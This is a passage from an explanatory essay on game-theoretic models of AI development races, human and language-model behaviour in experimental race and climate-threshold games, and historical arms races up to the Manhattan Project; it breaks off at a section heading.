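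A more dangerous technology also does not necessarily produce a more dangerous race. In Polborn's example, the risk rises from zero in proportion to x. Doubling the risk at every level of x makes the players stop at half the level, so the probability of catastrophe stays the same. For two players who value winning at 0.1, that probability is 6.7% if α = 3 and 42% if α = 30.

#### The most reckless player

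Polborn's other main result is that the player with the highest π, who values winning most, alone determines which safety levels can be equilibria. No player wants to be more careful than the rest, so only a move to a looser level could upset an equilibrium. Such a move adds the same risk whoever makes it, but the better odds of winning are worth most to the player with the highest π, so if that player wouldn't loosen further, nobody else would.

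In the worked example, if the second developer values winning at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the lowest lasting risk rises from 8.7% to 39%. The first developer's preferences haven't changed, but it raises its own risk to match its rival's, and its payoff falls to −0.36. If instead the second developer stays at 0.1 and the first becomes twice as careful, valuing winning at 0.05, the risk remains 8.7%.

In Polborn's model, a careful developer does not make the race safer by taking part if it differs from its rivals only in caring more about catastrophe, because its presence has no effect on the outcome. It could have an effect if it discovered a method that made every level of x safer or persuaded the most reckless player to care more about catastrophe, but the model includes neither possibility.

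The result relies on the assumption that matching a reckless rival adds no danger. This is true if the danger depends on a single unknown threshold, such as whether a certain kind of AI can be controlled at all, but not if each developer's system might fail for its own reasons. Two systems with independent 8.7% risks would have a combined risk of about 17%, which would give a careful developer a reason to hold back. Real AI systems are probably somewhere in between, since developers use similar methods but make their own mistakes. Polborn also notes that if pushing ahead cost money, players who value winning much less than their rivals might choose to stay behind.

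Another limitation is that each developer chooses only once, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time. If neither is ahead, both may pause while the danger is still small.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Polborn's players can end up with negative payoffs, but they always have a product to compete with and never consider leaving. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI's arrival.

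They find that each firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms race even though each expects to lose.

A simplified example shows how firms can keep racing even when they would all prefer that nobody built AGI. Suppose AGI brings a 30% risk of doom, every firm's payoff from doom is −1, and the winner gets 1 if there is no doom. With two equally matched firms, each expects 0.7/2 − 0.3, or +0.05. With three, each expects 0.7/3 − 0.3, or about −0.07, so all three would prefer that nobody built it. But if one of the three quits and the risk stays at 30%, its expected payoff falls to −0.30, because it still faces doom and can no longer win the prize. Quitting would leave it better off only if that brought the risk below about 7%. In an account of the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where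 Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda teach, Dziuda says firms race "because other firms are racing."

UChicago Harris suggests that the pressure to keep up with competitors helps explain why some AI executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. That pressure also gives them a self-interested reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes it. This explanation makes the executives' behavior consistent but doesn't prove that they are sincere, because an executive who wanted only money and used the warnings as advertising would do the same things.

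The argument also requires that AGI is likely to arrive whether or not the firm takes part. This is more plausible for the seventh-best developer than for one of the two leaders, whose departure might delay AGI or change how the other leader behaves.

#### Why a promise to slow down can slow rivals

In this model, if a firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. Two plausible reasons are that a rival needs less speed to keep up with a slower firm and that it has less to fear from losing to a careful firm than to a hasty one. The commitment has to be convincing because a rival that expects the firm to speed up again in secret has no reason to slow down.

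The same thing happens in the worked example from Polborn's model. If one developer could commit to the safe level, x = 1, before the other chose, the other's best choice would be about 1.015, compared with 1.087 in the race. The risk would fall from 8.7% to 1.5%. The restrained developer would win only about a third of the time, but its payoff would rise from −0.04 to +0.02. Polborn remarks that if the developers chose in turn, the result would be the least risky equilibrium of the original game, but with these numbers a first mover can do better than that by holding back.

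A promise may not always work this well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models N labs that compete for a prize. Each lab also has a business that keeps its value if the lab survives without winning. When one lab slows down a little, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down too. But if a rival's chance of winning is still well under a half, each extra month of lead now raises that chance by more than it did before, which gives the rival a reason to speed up.

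When the labs are nearly equal, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value of each lab's business, where N is the number of labs. With two labs this is always true. With three the prize has to be worth more than three times as much, and with five more than fifteen times. Even when the rivals slow down, they only partly match the first lab's restraint, and Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to every lab. The case for leading by example is therefore strongest when there are two close competitors and weaker when there are more.

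### Are two competitors worse than many?

The two models that Polborn worked on differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, more firms make the race riskier. In his own 2025 paper, risk is highest with two competitors, as long as the value of winning is no greater than the loss from a catastrophe. When all players in that paper's worked example are identical, the lowest lasting risk is 8.7% with two players, 6.5% with three and 1.7% with five. With six, all can stay at the completely safe level.

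This is the reverse of what happened to the fish farmers, who each bore a smaller share of the damage as their number grew. In Polborn's model the catastrophe kills the player who causes it, and dying is just as bad for that player when others die too. But the benefit of cheating shrinks as the number of players grows, because more rivals are harder to beat. With two players, loosening by 1% raises a player's chance of winning by about 12 percentage points. With five, it raises it by 9, from 20% to 29%.

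Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get a different answer because their firms have budgets. They hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. Each firm then puts a larger share of its budget into speed, which leaves less for safety across the industry. In Polborn's model, loosening restrictions doesn't use up resources, and a new rival doesn't reduce the resources of the others. The rival's product also adds danger of its own only if it is looser than all the others.

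In one version of Gan's model, the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each lab is responsible for a smaller share of it when there are more labs. Labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% figure from a published scenario and built it into the model, so the direction of the change is more informative than the levels.

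In the other version, each lab brings a fixed amount of danger. The pressure to race is greatest with three labs and eases after that, which is similar to Polborn's model. The total risk still rises with each lab up to five, the largest number Gan tried, because every lab adds danger.

The disagreement matters less for AI policy, because both models favor one developer over two. In Polborn's model, a single developer has no rival to beat and stays at a safer level. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. None of the models includes the danger of giving one company that much power, which is the main objection to having only one developer.

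Polborn's result also assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than the existing developers. If a third developer that values winning at 0.2 joins the original two, the lowest lasting risk rises to about 37% instead of falling to 6.5%. Polborn reasonably concludes that a diversity of developers is not necessarily harmful, but his model gives little reason to encourage new ones unless somebody can tell in advance how careful they will be.

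The 2026 model is also incomplete, because its result about the number of firms holds total resources fixed, while a new AI company usually brings in money that its investors would not all have given to existing ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety because a firm can then pay for both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with two or three developers but lower it in one with ten.

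According to the same account, a government project that puts safety ahead of speed is another way to improve the outcome, since private firms might respond by being more careful. Adding a competitor is otherwise dangerous in the model, but this one would have credibly promised not to race.

### What the models imply about malice

Nobody in these models wants a disaster. The teams in Armstrong's model give it the lowest possible score, and the two developers in the worked example consider it ten times as bad as winning is good. They still end up with risks that all of them would give something up to avoid, so malice is not needed to explain a dangerous race.

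Character can still matter. In Polborn's model, the result of the substitution test depends on which developer one replaces. If one developer values winning at 0.1 and the other at 0.2, replacing the first with someone more careful changes nothing, but replacing the second with someone like the first cuts the lowest lasting risk from 39% to 8.7%. An observer who studied only the first developer would wrongly conclude that character doesn't affect the race.

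The second developer isn't malicious either, since it considers a catastrophe to be five times as bad as winning is good. But a person with those values would be barely willing to play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, if surviving meant winning the prize. Most people would call that reckless, and in Polborn's model one such developer is enough to set the level of danger for everyone.

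## How people and language models behave in experimental races

In these models, developers always find their best response. Real people may not, so researchers have paid people to race against each other to see what they do. These experiments also come closer than anything else to running the substitution test, because they put strangers who didn't seek the role in the position of rival developers.

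In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers recruited online and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more each round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe pays 2.4 units and Safe pays 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe pays 2 units and Safe pays 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averages nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split it.

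A player who wins or ties after playing Unsafe can suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by the condition's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 20% risk in the 60% condition.

In the game, a player's setback does not harm the rival, whereas most worries about AI involve dangers that also fall on people who took no risks. The game is more like a race between two companies that might each bankrupt themselves by rushing than a race between two companies that might destroy the world.

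### When racing leaves both players worse off

If both players choose Safe throughout, each can expect 9 units from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. If both choose Unsafe throughout, each gets 18 from the rounds and the total is 68, but each player's chance of losing that total equals the maximum risk. The last column of the table shows the share of people's choices after the first round that were Unsafe.

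| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player is tempted by a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. The 10% condition is not a social dilemma, because two players who race do slightly better than two who stay Safe. The other two conditions are, because the total for racing falls below the 59 for staying Safe once the maximum risk passes 13.2%. Unsafe play is therefore evidence of a collective failure in those two conditions, where its rate was 56%, but not in the 10% condition, where its rate was highest.

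In those two conditions, playing Unsafe every round against a Safe rival would be a mistake. At a 60% risk of a setback, the player would win about 122 units but keep them only 40% of the time, for an expected payoff of 49. A single Unsafe move would put the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 6.7% risk of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 103, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

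### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, recording them before they collected any data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no detectable difference. They also expected people's willingness to take risks to predict their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Participants who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

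The 10% condition was added after the first results did not match the theory. People raced more in it, but 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. The difference between conditions is not statistically significant in the main regressions, which cover 338 people and control for nationality and other factors.

Fernández Domingos and Han then did an exploratory search for other patterns, meaning that they chose the analyses after seeing the results. Searching a large set of data will turn up chance patterns along with real ones, so a new experiment must confirm these findings before they count as established.

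The clearest pattern is that people tend to choose Unsafe after a rival does. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.607 in log-odds (p = 0.002). For example, if a player who stayed Safe in the last round and is level with the rival has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when the rival also stayed Safe, that chance rises to 65% when the rival chose Unsafe.

People were also more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind, the pattern that gave the paper its title. The coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level has a 57% chance when one step behind.

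This second finding is weaker than the title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe, another term of +0.466 more than cancels it, so being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. If the regression omits players' first-round choices, the p-value rises to 0.113. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran a preregistered type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that regression, the coefficients for the rival's last move (0.282, p = 0.057) and for position (−0.286, p = 0.064) both narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

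The effect of a player's position in the race is hard to study because Unsafe moves put a player ahead. The leaders will therefore include many people who like to race, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Giving some players a head start at random would show whether position itself changes how people play.

There was also no comparison group of people who developed their technology without a rival, so we can't tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay for it in every round.

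### An evolutionary model of the results

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han modeled a population in which players copy strategies that earn more than their own. Two of the four strategies, Always Safe and Always Unsafe, make the same choice every round. The other two repeat the rival's last choice and differ only in whether they open with Safe or Unsafe.

When players reliably copy successful strategies, Always Unsafe takes over in the 10% condition, with a predicted 99% rate of Unsafe play. In the 60% condition, the copycat strategy that opens with Unsafe takes over, and the predicted rate is 98%. In the 90% condition, the copycat that opens with Safe takes over, and the predicted rate is 2%. Real people's rate of Unsafe play did not drop this sharply between the 60% and 90% conditions.

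The model comes close to the human data only when copying is very unreliable. In the best fit, a player comparing two strategies has a 62% chance of picking the one that earns 50 units more, and 5% of changes are random. That version gets the direction of the differences right. But a model with adjustable noise can match three medians even if it is wrong about how people decide, so the fit adds little to the evidence that people copy their rivals.

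The model is more useful for showing how much depends on who bears the risk. In the 90% condition, the copycat that opens Safe does well because it can lose the race without suffering a setback. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, it stays half a step behind throughout and gets no prize, but it earns 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 for a player who races from the start. Losing would not protect a developer from a shared catastrophe, as Polborn's worked example showed.

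### Language models in the same race

People increasingly let language models act for them, which is one reason to ask how the models behave in the same position. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had each of seven models play the race against copies of itself. The study, which Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on, uses their human data for comparison.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

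GPT-5.4-nano was close to people on this measure, but it made its choices differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people, at 51%, though it played Unsafe far less often. Even for people, the program's predictions were only somewhat better than guessing.

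Claude Opus 5 was the only population that chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its overall rate of 33% matches a policy of always racing in the 10% condition and never in the other two, which is also the best joint policy for two players. That policy may be easier to follow for a model facing its own copy than for two rivals who have reason to distrust each other.

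The models' behavior also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano used one of the same three 95% of the time.

The race models give conflicting predictions about whether extra competitors make things worse, and the results from races with more than two players are too limited to settle the question. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

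Instructions had a far larger effect. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, taste for risk, as measured by a gamble, had almost no relation to behavior (a correlation of −0.015). The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the description was an instruction about how to play, while the gamble only measured an existing trait. Still, if a company delegated such decisions to a model, whoever wrote the instructions would have a lot of control over the outcome.

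It's unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested only one model in detail, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The seven models may well have done better, but a low rate of Unsafe play isn't by itself evidence of careful reasoning about risk.

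### When everyone shares the danger

Climate researchers have studied a different kind of game, in which players face a common catastrophe instead of racing for a prize. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) describes their design. Six people get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, everyone puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose it all with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

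A fair share is €20, which leaves a player with €20 for certain. Someone who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps an average of €36 at 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. So at 10% the group does better by letting the fund fail, much as two players do better by racing in the 10% condition of the race. At 90% the players are in an assurance game, because anyone who trusts the others to pay their shares does best by paying too. Even then, only about half of the groups reached the target. The players couldn't talk to each other, and each had to guess whether the others would pay.

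In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each group member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying any chips, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

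With a known threshold of 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups avoided the catastrophe. When the students knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, none of the 20 groups avoided it, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. Sixteen of those 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it.

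The payoffs explain most of this difference, because uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. With a known threshold, a fair share of 15 chips costs €6. If the others buy theirs, a student who buys none saves €6 but loses €15 in the catastrophe, and so ends up worse off. With an uncertain threshold, each chip between the 100th and the 200th cuts the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 with the chip's ordinary benefit. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20, though it brings the ten students €2 in total.

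Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges less reliable. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In the two known-threshold groups that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, roughly four in five students bought fewer than they had pledged. As in the race, a person's attitude to risk had no visible effect on behavior.

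If there is a level of capability at which AI becomes uncontrollable, nobody knows where it is, so developers are probably closer to the groups that failed. Barrett and Dannenberg's results also suggest that people can cooperate without knowing how bad a disaster would be, as long as they know what would cause it, but AI developers disagree about both the severity and the cause.

A later experiment had milder results. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played ten rounds, and each player started with $40. If a group failed, its players lost 90% of the money they had left. Groups avoided catastrophe 90% of the time when they knew that the threshold was $120. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, their average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 42%.

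Cooperation fell less than the drop from 90% to 42% suggests. Groups contributed $101 on average when the threshold was uncertain, compared with $119 when it was known. Complete safety would have cost them all their money, and Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that the best joint contribution was about $107, so these groups did nearly as well as they could have. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, by contrast, the best joint contribution was 200 chips, and groups with an uncertain threshold bought fewer than 80.

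Hurlstone and colleagues also tested warnings. Halfway through the game, they told some groups that the threshold was between $84 and $156, which did not improve the groups' chances of avoiding catastrophe. A narrower range of $108 to $132 raised the average chance to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, the increase could be luck. If tests of AI models locate a danger only roughly, they might not do much for cooperation either.

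Language models mostly contribute in this kind of game, whether or not they have a reason to. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play Milinski's game at eleven levels of risk. Four contributed about a fair share at every level above zero, and four contributed even at zero risk, when contributing had no benefit. When different models played together, one that held back in the last round could make an otherwise successful group fail. Models that look safe when tested with identical copies might therefore still fail in a group where a single member contributes less.

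### From players to companies and states

These experiments can show that a set of incentives is enough to produce a result among ordinary people. The players in the race weren't selected for ambition or greed, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time when it left both sides worse off. That supports the structural explanation. But at every level of risk, individual players ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe. Replacing one player could therefore change a particular race a great deal, even if it barely changed the average.

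These experiments can't show which game real AI developers are playing, because the experimenters chose the payoffs. Developers compete for a prize and may also face a shared catastrophe, but none of the experiments combines the two. People may look more reckless in the race than they would be if a mistake could hurt everyone. The catastrophe games have no prize for being ahead, so they may make cooperation look too easy.

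The small stakes are another problem, because how somebody plays for a £2 prize is weak evidence of how they would act with a company worth hundreds of billions, or their own life, at risk. Randomly sampled volunteers may also differ from chief executives, who sought their positions and may therefore be unusually competitive or unusually confident that they can handle the danger.

Companies and states also make decisions through boards, staff and officials, who can argue, resign or leak information. Unlike the players in the experiments, companies and states can merge, sue, sign treaties or punish each other in other areas. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make it costly to stay out of the agreement, rather than relying on fear of the damage.

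After each round, players in the race saw their rival's last move, exact progress and accumulated risk, whereas real AI developers usually have to guess these things. This difference matters a great deal if people respond most strongly to what a rival has just done, as the exploratory results suggest.

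## Beliefs about rivals and the history of technological races

A developer's guess about what its rival will do matters more in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma it doesn't matter, because racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. But the payoff of 5 for racing against a safe rival holds only if winning is good for the winner. A developer that wins by skipping precautions may end up with a powerful AI that it can't control. Suppose this danger cuts that payoff from 5 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

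| | B stays safe | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays safe** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by staying safe if B stays safe, but still does better by racing if B races. This is an assurance game with two equilibria, one in which both stay safe and one in which both race.

If A thinks B will stay safe with probability p, then staying safe is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to A, while racing is worth 2 whatever B does. Staying safe is therefore the better choice for A if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. For example, staying safe is worth 2.2 when p is 60% and 1.8 when p is 40%.

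Two developers can both prefer mutual restraint and be willing to keep to it, yet race anyway because each gives the other only a 40% chance of holding back. For developer A to hold back, it must believe both that developer B means well and that B trusts A, since B will race if it distrusts A.

The 50% threshold comes from the payoffs in the table. If A thinks that losing to a racing rival would mean living under that rival's rule, and scores that outcome −5 instead of 1, A needs to be 87.5% sure that B won't race. A disaster that hurts both sides leaves the threshold at 50% if it is just as likely with one racer as with two, because it lowers both of A's payoffs against a racing rival by the same amount. The threshold falls if the second racer adds to the danger.

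### The dispute over which game AI is

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, uses a model that can produce either game, despite its title. In the model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building AGI, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

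A country that accelerates against a baseline rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 (A), coming second is worth 20 (B), and the slower country still wins 30% of the time (x = 0.3). The gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16 and in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is above 16. Their payoffs imply that, in the assurance game, restraint is the better choice once a country's confidence that its rival will also hold back exceeds the gain divided by c. That threshold is 80% if c is 20, 50% if c is 32 and 16% if c is 100.

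Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, but they don't estimate c. They also assume that both countries see the risks the same way. If only one took the danger seriously, the other would race regardless, and the worried country would do best to race too.

Restraint is also harder to sustain among people who think AGI is close. In a second version of the model, the countries earn money from ordinary AI in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 10, so that accelerating still gains 6 overall. A baseline pace can nevertheless be stable if it earns more from ordinary AI than accelerating would, perhaps because customers dislike unreliable products. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an advantage of about 0.7 per round is enough. If the chance is 50%, the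 advantage has to be 6.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country sabotages the other. Adding repeated rounds, sudden "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

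#### The case that falling behind is intolerable

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so the survival of the free world depended on building it before China did. He also argued that a comfortable lead gives a country time to take precautions that it wouldn't have in a close race. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports this second argument, because the leader in the model takes more precautions as its lead grows.

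Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then accepted American terms. The American government would have to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

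#### The case that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumption behind a race to superintelligence is also the best reason not to race. A state would race only if it expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage. But an AI that powerful would also be the most dangerous to lose control of, rivals would have a strong reason to attack before it was finished, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government.

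They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Their example gives each side 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing against a restrained rival, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back while the rival races. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff for a side that sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will hold back. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is assigned a payoff of 10, a value nobody has measured.

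One of their own examples shows how a frightened state could still race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building at 5%, it would hold back, even though its own technology would be no safer.

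In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma and change two payoffs. They cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. They also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A decisive advantage might require a very large lead, and a trailing rival can steal the leading model or sabotage the data center where it runs.

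These two changes don't quite resolve the dilemma. Racing now yields the same payoff as restraint against a safe rival, but it still yields 1 instead of 0 against a racing one, so anyone with the slightest doubt about the other side should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as rankings, and they also argue that a country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. They think deterrence and cooperation can discourage a rival from racing. Much of their case depends on how rivals respond, which is a question for history more than for game theory.

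Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, goes further in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), comparing AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that although the ice may break if he sprints, Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than he would. Somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but here the winner may be the AI. If each extra sprinter makes the ice much more likely to break, it may be best to walk even when Bob is already running, in which case there is no dilemma. In Polborn's model, by contrast, matching a reckless rival adds no danger.

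Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fit most of these positions into one model. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the result depends on how much harm the catastrophe would do and how far apart the two states are. If the harm is great enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. If it is somewhat smaller, they are in an assurance game. If it is small and the states are nearly level, both race. In another case, the leader pauses and the state behind takes the opportunity to race.

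Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for an organization that campaigns for a moratorium, say that the room for a moratorium looks limited but is growing. Their evidence includes open letters and polls of the American public, which are weak evidence of how officials in Washington or Beijing rank the outcomes. Each of these models shows what a person would have to believe about losing control, losing to a rival, and the rival's plans in order to think that restraint makes sense, but none shows which game AI development is.

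### The security dilemma

One common source of mistaken beliefs about rivals is the *security dilemma*, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbors can't be sure that protection is all it wants, and they arm in response. Everyone ends up less safe, even if no one planned an attack. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, who really would exploit each other, states in a pure security dilemma only fear being exploited.

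Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage over defenders and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If both conditions are reversed, a state can protect itself without frightening others, for example by building fixed fortifications.

AI is hard to sort into offense and defense. A model that helps a country find and fix flaws in its own software can also find flaws in another country's software. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. The researchers aren't sure that AI favors attackers. Some analysts fear that it could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, while others expect countermeasures to work.

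In a 1976 book on misperception, Jervis also warned against treating every rivalry as a security dilemma. Threats provoke a frightened rival, but concessions encourage an aggressive one. A government that is sure which kind it faces will make bad mistakes if it is wrong. Three weapons programs from the last century show how governments and scientists have handled uncertainty about a rival.

### The Manhattan Project

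In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter, so the fear was reasonable. The Manhattan Project began in 1942, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. But German officials decided in June 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, so the Americans had no competitor for most of the project.

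According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They seem to have made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they were told. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that their work had not gone beyond small experiments.

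Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared a German bomb. Near the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he resigned and went back to England. *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, quotes him as saying, "I decided that my presence there was no longer justified." The Nuclear Museum's profile of him adds an earlier reason. By Rotblat's account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

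Rotblat first told this story publicly in 1985. The historian Alex Wellerstein cautions that it is more complicated than the usual version. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) describes Rotblat as "supposedly" the only person to leave Los Alamos over the matter. Officially, Rotblat went because he was concerned for his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

Even if conscience was only part of his motive, very few others left. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that few people at the laboratory asked whether to continue, although Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945. The scientists tested their bomb on July 16, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on August 6.

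Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the Manhattan Project started, but not why it continued into 1945. By then the United States was trying to end the war with Japan, the Soviet Union was a future rival, and the project had spent $2 billion and was nearly finished. This suggests that reassurance alone may not stop an AI race, because a race can continue after its original opponent is gone, with a new opponent or with none.

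#### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

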